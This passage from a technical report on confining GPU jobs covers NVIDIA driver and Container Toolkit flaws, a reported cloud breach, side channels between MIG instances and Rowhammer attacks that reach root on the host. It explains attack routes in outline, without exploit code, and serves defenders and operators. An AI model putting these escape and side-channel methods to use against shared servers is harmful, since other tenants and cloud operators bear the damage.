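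Some users have removed flags and found that ROCm still runs. In *ROCM Container, questions on securing containers*, noite dropped SYS_PTRACE, kept the seccomp filter on and ran the container as an ordinary user, while still using host networking and the host's IPC namespace. This is one person's setup, and ktabrizi's program did need something that Docker's filter blocked. Some programs do need system calls that the filter blocks, but probably only a few, and AMD could publish a filter that allows them. AMD's advice to switch the filter off goes back years. An older AMD page, *Deploy ROCm Docker containers*, recommends doing so for scientific computing.

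SYS_PTRACE lets a program debug other processes, so it is reasonable to grant while a developer is looking for a bug. Some communication libraries can also use a system call that depends on this capability to copy data directly between processes, but they have other methods. In a container with its own PID namespace, the capability applies only to that container's processes, so it is less dangerous than host networking or a privileged container. Most jobs still don't need it once debugging is done.

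Like AMD, Alibaba Cloud starts a training benchmark in a privileged container with host networking and the host's IPC namespace. A customer who rents the whole machine for one benchmark risks little, because nobody else is using it. On a shared server, the same command would expose everyone's jobs, and it contains no warning about that risk.

Kubernetes can refuse such commands, but its built-in policies are too coarse for RDMA. The Baseline policy, the middle of three levels, forbids privileged containers, use of the host's network and IPC namespaces, explicitly disabling seccomp, and adding the IPC_LOCK capability. An administrator who needs only IPC_LOCK may set the job's whole Kubernetes namespace (a named section of the cluster, unrelated to Linux namespaces) to the Privileged level, which permits everything. To avoid this, the administrator has to write a separate admission rule that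 allows IPC_LOCK and keeps the other restrictions.

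## Security flaws in GPU drivers and container tools

An operator who has removed every unnecessary flag from a GPU container still has to trust two pieces of privileged software: the kernel driver, which the job can reach through device files for as long as it runs, and the tools that put those files into the container before the job starts. Researchers have found serious flaws in both. On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud, a South Korean cloud company, blamed a break-in on flaws in NVIDIA's driver.

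### What NVIDIA's driver bulletins report

NVIDIA announces driver flaws in batches, along with the driver versions that fix them. Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalog. NVIDIA published at least four batches between October 2025 and September 2026.

NVIDIA disclosed at least seven GPU driver flaws in October 2025. Its *Security Bulletin* (2025) describes one as a race condition in the Linux driver that might let an attacker gain privileges and run code. Several others could only crash the system. heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* lists the fixed Linux driver versions as 535.274.02, 570.195.03 and 580.95.05, and reports no known attacks at the time.

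Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) lists at least five more for January 2026. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* attributes them to two kinds of memory error: use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory it has already released, and integer overflow, where a number becomes too large for the space that holds it. On 30 September NVIDIA published another five high-severity flaws, most of which allow an attacker to run code and gain privileges, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026).

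The 19 May 2026 batch is the best documented. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) describes 15 flaws individually. They are grouped below by their worst consequence.

| Worst consequence | Flaws | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker runs code or gains privileges | 6 | Three in the Linux driver or code shared with Windows, one in a kernel layer on an unnamed platform, one in Windows only, one in the virtual GPU manager |
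| The attacker reads or changes data | 4 | Three in the driver, one in the virtual GPU manager |
| The system or GPU crashes or hangs | 5 | Two in shared-memory code, one in driver locks, one in a kernel module, one in the management of GPU partitions |

The virtual GPU manager is host software that divides a GPU among virtual machines, so a job in an ordinary container can't normally reach it. Excluding the flaw in that manager and the Windows flaw leaves three or four of the six worst flaws that could affect a containerized job on Linux. The fixed Linux driver versions are 535.309.01, 580.159.03 and 595.71.05, according to Vulners.

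TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* lists 14 flaws in this batch and calls most of them high-severity, while Cybersecurity Help lists 15 and rates them all as low. The ratings probably differ so much because Cybersecurity Help uses its own scale and gives a lot of weight to whether an attacker can exploit a flaw remotely.

### Why a local flaw is serious on a shared GPU server

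MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187*, the official record of the worst flaw in the May batch, describes a use-after-free in the Linux driver with a "local" attack vector, meaning the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. This is a real obstacle on a personal computer, where the attacker first has to trick the owner into running something, but a GPU cloud lets anyone with a credit card run programs on its machines.

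The flaw scores 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for severity. Under version 3.1 of that scale, a local flaw like this one can score above 8.4 only if its effects reach beyond the security boundary of the flawed component. For a job in a container, the worrying case is that they reach the host and everyone else's jobs on it.

OSG, a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, told its members to address the May vulnerabilities first on shared GPU systems and those that run untrusted or externally supplied jobs. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies the Linux driver as the most relevant part of NVIDIA's announcements that month, which also covered model-serving software. A European counterpart, EGI SVG's *HIGH risk Nvidia driver vulnerabilities* (2026), called for urgent action on machines open to unprivileged users.

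Updating a driver can mean stopping the GPU jobs or rebooting the machine. Training programs usually save their progress at intervals, so a planned restart need not lose much work. But restarting takes coordination when a single run uses hundreds of machines, and four batches in a year would mean doing it about once a quarter.

A shorter list of allowed commands might protect a server until the update is installed. It is hard to tell how often this would work, because Cybersecurity Help says only that the worst May flaw arises "when handling driver operations", which could be nearly anything the driver does.

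### What outsiders found in the published source

Bastide (2025), a researcher at the security company Quarkslab, reviewed NVIDIA's open kernel modules by hand, concentrating on commands that allocate and manage memory, and found two flaws. The first was a null-pointer dereference in the shared-memory module, nvidia-uvm. In this kind of flaw, the driver tries to use an object that isn't there, and the kernel stops the operation with an error. The second was a use-after-free in the core nvidia module.

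NVIDIA's October 2025 bulletin lists denial of service as the only consequence in the entry that matches the first flaw. But Bastide showed that an unprivileged program could combine this flaw with the second to read and write the kernel's memory, which amounts to control of the machine. Administrators who patch by severity and postpone flaws listed as only causing crashes may therefore leave a machine open to takeover.

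Bastide tested this on a laptop rather than a GPU server, and ran the program as an ordinary process outside any container. The demonstration also relied on another device usually found in laptops but not in servers. It therefore proves that the flaws were serious, but not that an attacker in a rented container could have exploited them in the same way. However, the affected code runs in the host's kernel in both cases, and a container with the GPU's device files can send commands to it.

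NVIDIA fixed both flaws in the October 2025 update. Because the source is public, Bastide could also inspect the fixes. Bastide thought the second was narrow enough to leave similar mistakes elsewhere, but had not tested this.

NVIDIA began publishing its driver source in 2022. One of the main benefits is that outsiders can check both what was wrong and what a repair changed. The published files also define many commands and their parameters, which let Bastide send commands directly to the driver without NVIDIA's own libraries. A hostile job can do the same, so a check that exists only in those libraries won't stop it. Most of the commands are open to unprivileged users.

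The libraries and the GPU's firmware remain proprietary. A reviewer can read how the kernel module handles a command but cannot read the CUDA library to find out when, or whether, it sends that command. An operator applying least privilege needs that information to know which commands are safe to refuse, and gVisor's developers still have to get it by experiment.

Publishing the source code also helps attackers, who can read it and compare patched and unpatched versions. It probably still helps defenders more, because attackers could already study the compiled modules with more effort, while many people who would report a flaw to NVIDIA would not have looked for one without the source. But this benefit depends on operators installing patches before attackers work out what they fix.

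In its public acknowledgments, NVIDIA credits Bastide for the use-after-free and also lists researchers at VU Amsterdam, Tsinghua University, Tencent and Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, among others. These credits cover all kinds of NVIDIA products, so they can't be used to count driver audits. Nor can the number of remaining flaws be estimated from the two found in one person's review of one part of the driver.

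### What fuzzing tests

Fuzzing takes less work than reading code to look for flaws. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program with automatically generated inputs, checks for errors, and keeps the inputs that reach code it hasn't run before. For GPUs, the choice of program matters a great deal.

Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026), in *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, present a fuzzer for CUDA programs. Both work at NVIDIA. They identify three obstacles that had held back earlier attempts:

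- Earlier fuzzers tested GPU programs separately from the ordinary code that calls them. This produces false alarms, because the fuzzer supplies inputs that the calling code would never pass on.
- Fuzzers had no way to see which GPU instructions an input had reached, so they could not tell which inputs were worth keeping.
- The tools that measure this coverage did not work together with the tools that detect memory errors.

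cuFuzz runs the whole program, so only inputs that can really occur reach the GPU. It adds measuring code to the GPU instructions with a tool called NVBit and merges the results with coverage from the processor's side. It can also keep a program running between inputs, which avoids starting it from scratch each time.

In Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis's discussion of "kernel-level" fuzzing, "kernel" means a GPU kernel, not the operating system kernel. cuFuzz looks for bugs in applications and libraries. Such bugs could let a malicious input take over a job. cuFuzz does not test the driver, which determines whether the attacker can then get beyond that job.

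GraphicsFuzz, an older project, tested graphics drivers by giving them large numbers of small graphics programs, called shaders, to compile and run. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that it found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver its developers tried, across all the major GPU designers. Some of the bugs had security consequences. A web page could read the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone, and visiting another could crash Windows 10. NVIDIA fixed a flaw that could freeze a Linux machine.

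Those results are from about 2017 and concern graphics, so they are weak evidence of how many flaws NVIDIA's compute driver has today. Google bought the company behind GraphicsFuzz in 2018 and turned the bugs into tests for Vulkan, a graphics standard that many vendors implement. A driver must pass those tests to count as conformant, so one that reintroduces an old bug will fail. Google's engineers also wrote hundreds of tests for driver code that existing tests missed. CUDA, by contrast, is one company's product and no outside body certifies it, so an outsider who finds a flaw in its driver can report it but cannot make NVIDIA test later versions for it.

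### Why container setup runs with the host's privileges

Because the driver's libraries have to match the host's kernel driver, a container image can't include them in advance unless its author knows which driver every host will have. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit solves this by adding the host's own copies when a container starts. As Wiz, a cloud security company, describes it, the process under Docker goes roughly like this:

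1. Docker prepares a description of the container and hands it to NVIDIA's runtime, which the toolkit has installed as the default.
2. NVIDIA's runtime adds an extra step, called a hook, and passes the description to runc, the program that actually creates containers.
3. runc begins to set up the container from its image and then runs the hook.
4. The hook mounts the GPU's device files, libraries and tools into the container's file system.
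5. runc finishes applying the container's restrictions and starts the program inside.

The hook has to run on the host, with the host's privileges, because a container has no access to the host's files and should not be able to mount them itself. Step 4 is therefore risky, because the hook works on a file system whose contents came from a possibly hostile image builder, before many of the container's restrictions are in force. Even a perfect seccomp filter for the job would not help, since it does not apply to the hook.

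An attacker needs to control code running in the container to exploit a driver flaw, but needs to control the image itself to exploit a flaw in the hook. A company that runs only images built by its own staff is therefore fairly safe from attacks on the hook, even if its researchers run whatever Python code they like. A cloud provider that accepts customers' images is exposed to both kinds of attack.

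On Kubernetes, operators often install the driver and the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which runs its own containers on each machine. Several of these containers are privileged and share the host's process ID and IPC namespaces. According to NVIDIA's *Security Considerations*, they need this access to use the host's file system and hardware, restart system services such as the one that manages containers, and load and unload kernel modules.

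Code in a kernel module runs with the kernel's full power, so a container that may load modules of its choice controls the machine, whatever else its settings forbid. Administrators can avoid loading the driver from a container by building it into the machine's image beforehand, but then every driver update requires a new image. The jobs themselves don't inherit any of these privileges. NVIDIA advises keeping everyone except the cluster's administrators out of the Kubernetes namespace where the GPU Operator runs, because anyone who controls its containers controls every GPU machine in the cluster.

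### Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

In September 2024 Wiz found that a malicious image could break out of its container while the NVIDIA Container Toolkit was setting up the container. The flaw, CVE-2024-0132, was a race condition in which the toolkit checked something in the container's file system and acted on it later, after it could have changed. An attacker could gain access to all the host's files and from there take full control of the host.

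NVIDIA's first fix, in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit, was incomplete. NVIDIA's security team noticed the remaining flaw, which has its own CVE number, and Wiz withheld the technical details until version 1.17.4 fixed it.

| Flaw | Class | Consequence | Fixed in toolkit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Race between check and use | Access to the host's files, then control of the host | 1.16.2, incompletely |
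| CVE-2025-23359 | Bypass of that repair | The same | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Privileged setup step trusts settings from the image | Attacker's code runs as root on the host | 1.17.8 |

Wiz found that the first flaw worked on several cloud providers. In some cases, it allowed an attacker to take over an entire Kubernetes cluster shared by many customers. Wiz did this as research and reported it, so it is evidence of what an attacker could have done, not of an actual attack.

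The flaw also affected gVisor, although one of the steps Wiz used to gain full control did not work there unchanged on some Linux distributions. The flawed tool runs on the host before the job starts, so gVisor's Sentry does not shield it from the image. A stronger sandbox around the job therefore gives little protection from a flaw in the setup.

Containers configured through the Container Device Interface (CDI) avoided CVE-2024-0132. With CDI, the container software receives a description of the devices and files to add, and the affected part of the toolkit never runs. Podman supports CDI directly. Setting up the GPU still required host privileges, but it did not require the affected code, which existed for compatibility with older setups.

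CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz named NVIDIAScape, has a simpler cause. The hook ran as root but accepted settings from the container's image. Version 1.17.8 stops those settings from reaching the hook. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) report in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that they could still exploit the flaw on several GPU clouds in tests between April and July 2026. They gained root on the virtual machines that ran the containers, but did not try to break out of those machines.

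NVIDIA's list for the GPU Operator contains seven toolkit flaws, which the company fixed over four releases from 1.16.2 to 1.17.4, and NVIDIAScape is an eighth. That is a lot for a tool with such a limited task, and it supports the general rule that a small privileged program deserves more scrutiny than its size suggests. But these flaws are much easier to deal with than those in the driver, because updating the toolkit is simpler than replacing a kernel driver, and operators can block the usual route of attack by accepting only trusted images.

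### The break-in at NHN Cloud

In a notice of 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, stated that an attacker had exploited flaws in NVIDIA GPU drivers to breach containers at its Gwangju site, the country's National AI Data Center. The company also stated that it had found malware. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the site serves about 200 institutions and companies.

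The malware was on some of the hypervisors that run customers' virtual machines. NHN Cloud also found signs that some customers' machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses. It says the first attempt was on 29 November at about 5:25 a.m. According to ThreatRoundup, NHN Cloud reported the incident to the Korea Internet & Security Agency, blocked the attacker's addresses, isolated the machines used in the attack and began to notify affected customers.

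Much of what one would like to know was still missing in the first days after the notice:

- **The flaws.** NHN Cloud has not named them. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) notes that it has given no driver version either. The five flaws of 30 September are obvious candidates, but nobody outside the investigation knows whether the attacker used any of them, an older flaw, or one that NVIDIA has not yet repaired.
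- **Stolen data.** NHN Cloud has not confirmed that personal data left its systems. Communication with an outside address could mean theft, but it could also be malware asking for instructions.
- **The date of the breach.** NHN Cloud knows when the first attempt came but was still working out when one succeeded.
- **The way from the container to the hypervisors.** A driver flaw could have led there directly if both used the same host kernel. But NHN Cloud also disabled part of a compromised management tool and revoked privileges that it believes had leaked, so the attacker may have covered some of the distance with stolen access.

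The reports even differ on what the driver flaw did. Faisal writes that the attacker used it to break into a container. That would be odd, because the driver flaws NVIDIA discloses mostly require an attacker who can already run code on the machine. It seems more likely that the attacker started inside a container, perhaps as a customer or through a customer's hacked program, and used the flaw to get out.

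All of this comes from NHN Cloud's own account. Only the company has the logs, but it also has a reason to prefer an explanation that involves a supplier's mistake. A driver flaw and a slow update could both be to blame. If the attacker used one of the September flaws, NHN Cloud had about two months to install the fix.

The incident nonetheless changes the balance of evidence, because Bastide and Wiz showed what a capable attacker could do, while NHN Cloud reports an actual attack at a data center that also served customers unconnected to the attacker's job. If investigators confirm the company's account, harm from GPU drivers will no longer be hypothetical. If they find that the attacker got in another way, the evidence for such harm will again be limited to demonstrations and bulletins, which are still enough to justify prompt updates.

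### What vulnerability counts can show

In August 2026, Nanos and colleagues counted CVEs per quarter in the NVIDIA driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, and found no clear rise. They had expected a rapid one, because AI models can now search code for flaws. Results for the Linux kernel were mixed, and the change was not statistically significant.

The paper did find a surge in reported flaws across NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software as a whole. The most likely reason, according to the paper, is that more people use these libraries and developers change them more often. AI tools may also be finding more flaws, or adding flaws to the code they help write.

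The lack of a rise is useful evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose a product averages ten flaws a quarter and researchers find them independently. Chance alone would typically move the quarterly count by about three in either direction, so a real increase of 30% would be hard to detect for some time. NVIDIA's driver flaws arrive in batches, which makes the quarterly numbers vary even more. Nanos and colleagues also published before the September batch and the break-in at NHN Cloud.

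Counts of reported flaws depend on how hard people look and what they gain by reporting. A company that pays for reports will usually hear of more flaws than one that doesn't. Nanos and colleagues describe a researcher who lost a $10,000 reward from AMD after the company changed its rules retroactively, which is unlikely to encourage other researchers to report flaws. They also found that companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding flaws with AI, reported significantly more flaws than comparable companies outside it. The participants may have looked harder or wanted to advertise their work, so the higher counts don't show that their software had become worse.

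Reports can also arrive too late to be useful. If a new AI model makes a flaw easy to find, several people may find it in the same week, while publishing a CVE takes at least a week. Nanos and colleagues suggest that some developers may therefore stop publishing CVEs, though they looked for signs of this and found none.

For someone deciding how to confine a GPU job, the number of flaws matters more than whether it is rising or falling. Even with a steady count, NVIDIA repairs several flaws every few months through which a program might take over the kernel. Those flaws were present before the repair, and an attacker needs only one of them.

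The risk the driver adds depends on what else the job can reach. A job in an ordinary container can already call most of the Linux kernel, so NVIDIA's driver enlarges an attack surface that is already large. The kernel has thousands of CVEs a year, although its developers assign numbers to many bugs that no attacker could use. In gVisor, the job can reach very little of the host's kernel directly, so the driver probably accounts for most of the remaining risk from kernel flaws. An operator therefore gains more from updating the driver quickly or moving it off the host when the rest of the sandbox is stronger.

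## Isolation between jobs on one GPU

Two jobs on the same GPU can affect each other even if the driver has no flaws, because they share the card's memory chips, caches and scheduler. Linux's controls can keep a job from opening the device file, but they cannot separate jobs inside the card. That separation depends on how the operator divides the GPU.

### Four ways to share a GPU

By default, jobs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns (time-slicing). Each CUDA program has a context, the GPU's equivalent of a process, with its own page table, so one program cannot address another's memory. *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the GPU also discards its stored address translations at every switch. Time-slicing wastes capacity, because switching takes time and a small job leaves most of the GPU idle during its turn.

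NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) avoids this waste by running several programs' work at the same time. NVIDIA intends it for one user's cooperating programs. Zhang, Allen and colleagues wrote in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) that MPS gives its clients no separate address spaces, while Pavlidakis and colleagues found that it does protect memory. NVIDIA gave each client its own address space in the Volta generation of 2017, which probably explains the difference. Both papers report that MPS does not isolate faults. When Pavlidakis and colleagues had one client make an illegal memory access, the MPS server and all the other clients stopped too.

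Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced in 2020 with the A100 data-center card, divides the hardware itself. It can split some GPU models into as many as seven instances, each with its own compute cores, memory controllers, memory and part of the main (L2) cache. The instance sizes are fixed in advance, and Pavlidakis and colleagues note that changing them requires resetting the whole GPU.

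NVIDIA's virtual GPU software (vGPU) shares a card among virtual machines. Each machine has its own driver and a fixed part of the GPU's memory, but the machines take turns on the compute cores. An operator can also give each virtual machine a MIG instance. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues could not find a cloud provider that used vGPU to share cards between customers, though several rented out MIG instances.

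| Mode | Memory | Caches | Illegal memory access by one job | Performance counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate address spaces on the same chips | Shared | Stops that job only | Shared, normally for privileged users only |
| MPS | Separate address spaces on recent cards, same chips | Shared | Can stop every job | Shared, normally for privileged users only |
| MIG | Separate address spaces and memory channels | L2 cache divided, some smaller structures shared | Stops that job only | Separate for each instance |
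| vGPU without MIG | A fixed part for each virtual machine | Shared | Normally stays within the virtual machine | Off unless the host's administrator allows them |

A hardware memory error can affect more programs than an illegal memory access. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that on NVIDIA's Ampere workstation cards, an error that the card cannot correct stops every program on the GPU and leaves the GPU unusable until it is reset. The A100 and later data-center cards can limit the damage to the application that triggered the error.

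Performance counters can reveal one user's work to another, even when each job has a whole GPU. *NVBleed* (2025) describes how ordinary users can detect activity on other GPUs by reading counters for NVLink, the connection between GPUs.

### Leaks between MIG instances

MIG offers the strongest separation of the four, and several groups have tested it for two kinds of leak. In a covert channel, which Lampson described, a program with access to the victim's data deliberately transmits it. In a side channel, the attacker learns something from the victim's ordinary activity. In all the studies below, the attacker already has an instance on the victim's GPU and can only obtain information, not change data or take over the host.

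Zhang and colleagues found that MIG on Ampere cards does not divide the last level of the translation lookaside buffer, a small cache of recent address translations. On Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG instances, they used this shared cache to send data from one instance to another at up to 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8% accuracy. The rate stayed above 25 kilobits per second while the victim was training a neural network.

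This was a covert channel, so the attacker also needs a program in the victim's instance, such as a malicious library the victim has installed. At 31 kilobits per second, a model with 8 billion two-byte parameters would take about 48 days to send, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a hundredth of a second. In a preliminary side-channel test without a sender, Zhang and colleagues could also tell which of six machine learning frameworks a neighbor was running.

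The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket, but they had heard nothing more when they published. NVIDIA has since said that it mitigated this leak in its next GPU generation, Hopper. *Veiled Pathways* (2024) found further channels between MIG instances in parts of the GPU outside its compute cores, including one that relies on changes in the memory's operating frequency.

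*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) tested the second generation of MIG, used in Hopper cards, on an H100 and an H200. The L2 cache is divided between instances, and one instance cannot push another's data out of it. However, a memory barrier, which makes the GPU finish some memory operations before it begins others, slightly delays certain reads in other instances. Starting a GPU program on Hopper triggers a barrier, so an attacker can tell when another instance starts a program.

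The researchers used this timing to identify which language model a neighbor was running, with about 94% accuracy. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, they also determined the exact length of answers between 30 and 100 tokens (pieces of words) 97.4% of the time. The attack does not reveal the text. It also works well only if the victim's model handles one request at a time, because with several requests the attacker sees a set of lengths but cannot match each one to a request. Gu and colleagues argue that people who rent a fraction of a GPU often run one request at a time, which seems plausible. On the older A100 and A30, starting a GPU program doesn't trigger a barrier, so these side-channel attacks failed, though the covert channel still worked.

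NVIDIA did not tell the researchers about any planned fix for Hopper. It said the newer Blackwell cards isolate instances more strongly, which makes the signal harder to detect. The researchers had no AMD hardware to test, but AMD investigated its own cards and planned to advise customers to follow its existing guidance on side channels.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies the GH200, which combines an Arm processor and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can use the processor's memory directly. Hardware counters record how often it does so, and when the count for a page reaches a threshold, the driver moves that page into the GPU's own memory. The paper reports that all MIG instances share one pool of 256 counters. The instances also share the driver, so one tenant's requests can delay pages that another tenant is waiting for.

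The tests ran on machines from CloudLab, a research facility, and Lambda, a cloud company. Each tenant had a container with its own MIG instance and no administrator rights. A covert channel through the counters carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, and one through the driver's delays was slightly slower. The delays also identified the neighbor's language model with around 90% accuracy or better and revealed roughly how many tokens it processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The token estimate was tested on only 20 prompts to one small model, so it may not hold for a busy service. Even a tenant that ran nothing on the GPU leaked some information, because its ordinary memory operations on the CPU also delayed the driver.

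NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue, arguing that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The first reason is fair, since nobody recovered a prompt or a model's parameters. The second is irrelevant because, as Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply, the attack does not depend on sharing NVLink. If NVIDIA regards such leaks as acceptable, customers with sensitive workloads cannot assume that "isolated" means other tenants learn nothing.

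A full fix would give each instance its own counters and separate the driver's work for different tenants. NVIDIA's vGPU software already gives each virtual machine its own driver, but NVIDIA does not support it on Arm processors such as the one in the GH200. The vGPU software might also just move the delays into the host software that coordinates those drivers.

### Leaks under time-slicing and virtual GPUs

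Jobs that take turns share more hardware than MIG instances do. Lin and colleagues list earlier attacks on shared GPUs that recovered pixels and model parameters. The schedule can also leak information. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a side channel that exploits how the GPU switches between jobs, though the attacker must already be able to run programs on the same GPU.

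Jobs in separate virtual machines still share hardware when they run on the same GPU. Jin, Guo and Zhang demonstrated the first side-channel attacks between virtual machines that share a GPU through vGPU. They used the same kind of address-translation cache that Zhang and colleagues had found MIG does not divide. The attacker needs a virtual machine on the victim's GPU and, again, obtains only information.

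Some older leaks directly exposed data left in GPU memory. In 2014, researchers reconstructed web pages from GPU memory that a browser had released without clearing. LeftoverLocals, a flaw that the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024, let a program read what another program on the same GPU had left in fast local memory, and so recover a language model's answers. The flaw affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not those from NVIDIA. Apple fixed it in its newest chips, Qualcomm released a firmware update for some devices, and AMD announced a protective mode that administrators would have to switch on.

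Google Cloud advises against GPU time-sharing for containers in its gVisor sandbox because the GPU "isn't fully isolated between Pods". gVisor's checks on driver commands cannot stop two jobs from using the same cache or memory chips. People usually sandbox a job because they don't trust it, which makes it risky to run other jobs on the same GPU. The advice matters less if all the jobs on a GPU belong to one user, since a leak would then reveal little that the user doesn't already know.

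### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. If a program activates one row of a chip often enough in a short time, neighboring rows can lose charge and their bits can flip, even if the program has no permission to write there. Permission checks don't stop this because the program accesses only its own memory. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

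*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first study to produce Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics card. It found eight on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. The study used the flips to make machine learning models less accurate. To corrupt a victim's data this way, an attacker only needs to run ordinary CUDA programs on the same card.

According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*, NVIDIA responded by advising customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). ECC stores extra bits that let the card correct one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detect two. Three wrong bits in the same block can go unnoticed. ECC was enough protection while attackers could cause only a few scattered flips.

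Three studies in 2026 showed that corrupting data in GPU memory can lead to control of the host. The GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory, so a bit flip there can change which memory a program reaches. Two of the attacks, GeForge and GDDRHammer, gained root on hosts with the IOMMU switched off. *GPUBreach* (2026) showed that switching it on is not enough to protect the host, because the IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of the driver's memory, and the kernel driver did not handle corrupted data there safely.

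Lin and colleagues then defeated ECC. Their attack, GPUThor, produces thousands of times more flips than GPUHammer did on the same model of card.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, ECC off | Worst consequence shown | Root with the IOMMU on | Root with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Corrupted data | Not shown | Not shown |
| GeForge | 18 | Root on the host | Not shown | Not shown |
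| GPUBreach | 45 | Root on the host | Yes | Not shown |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Root on the host | Not shown | Not shown |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root on the host | Yes | Yes |

With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors on the A6000 that the card detected but could not correct, about one an hour. Each one made the GPU unusable until it was reset. They also caused one error that ECC missed, which was enough to gain root on the host even with the IOMMU on. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 could also be used to gain root, but only on a host with the IOMMU off.

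The attacker needs to run CUDA programs on the card but doesn't need administrator rights. In the ECC tests, the attacker also had sole use of the card. Finding a usable error took about four days, so a job that runs for a few minutes is a much smaller risk than a customer who rents the card for a week.

The type of card matters even more. GPUThor worked on all four Ampere workstation models tested, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, none of which supports MIG. It caused no bit flips on the tested cards with HBM, the memory used in most GPUs for large training runs, or on newer cards with GDDR6. Those results are reassuring for large clusters, but they don't prove that HBM is immune. GPUHammer also seemed to pose little danger to a card with ECC until someone found a stronger method.

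The researchers informed NVIDIA in April 2026, and the company issued a security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The attack code was due to become public on 15 November. OSG (2026), the research-computing consortium, told its members that NVIDIA advises turning on both ECC and the IOMMU and not relying on a driver update alone. Both settings are still worth using because together they limit an attacker to the rare errors that ECC misses. ECC takes up 6.25% of these cards' memory and can slow programs by up to 10%.

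Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although Lin and colleagues found that the counter stops being reliable after a few thousand errors. Better protection has to come from the hardware, through stronger error correction or extra refreshing of at-risk memory rows. But in *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one such refresh mechanism in GPU memory as a side channel.

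### Confidential computing protects the job from the host

Confinement protects the host from a job, and confidential computing does the reverse. It lets a customer process private data on a server whose owner they don't fully trust. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the Hopper generation.

The job runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host cannot read. Before the job sends anything to the GPU, the GPU and the driver inside that machine agree on further keys to protect the data that passes between them. The data is not encrypted in the GPU's memory, because the compute cores have to work on it. Its protection there depends on hardware that blocks access from outside.

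The customer also needs to know that the GPU is genuine. The GPU therefore signs an attestation report with keys derived from a unique identity fixed in the chip during manufacture. The customer can check the report before releasing any data.

NVIDIA's design assumes that the attacker may control the host's operating system, its hypervisor and the connection between processor and GPU. It does not stop the host from shutting the job down. It also does not protect against laboratory attacks that open up the chip, or against an attacker who takes over the customer's own virtual machine.

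Confidential computing can make it harder for an operator to confine a job. The virtual machine still limits what the job can reach on the host, but the host can no longer read the job's memory or inspect the commands it sends to the GPU. A proxy like gVisor's would have to run inside the customer's virtual machine, where a hostile customer could remove it.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined NVIDIA's system on an H100 in a server with AMD processors. (The lead author is Zhongshu Gu of IBM Research, not the Cheng Gu of *Behind Bars*.) Much of the system is proprietary, so they modified the open parts of the driver and watched how the driver communicated with the rest of the system. They could not determine which of two small processors on the GPU produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents identify different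 ones. They consider this harmless because both processors are inside the protected area, but it shows that outsiders can verify little of the system.

Gu and colleagues also tested the separate paths by which data move between processor and GPU, including ordinary transfers, shared memory and reports of memory faults. NVIDIA added encryption to each path differently so that existing programs would keep working, which leaves more places for mistakes. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study as evidence that these channels can leak data even under confidential computing. To exploit such a leak, an attacker must already control the host or the connection to the GPU.

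NVIDIA plans to let a confidential job use a single MIG instance, which would be much cheaper than a whole GPU. It had not released the driver for this when Gu, Levine and colleagues tested MIG, so they could not check whether their side channel works there. If the side channel does work, a customer protected from the host's owner could still leak information to another customer on the same GPU.

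### Separating jobs in software

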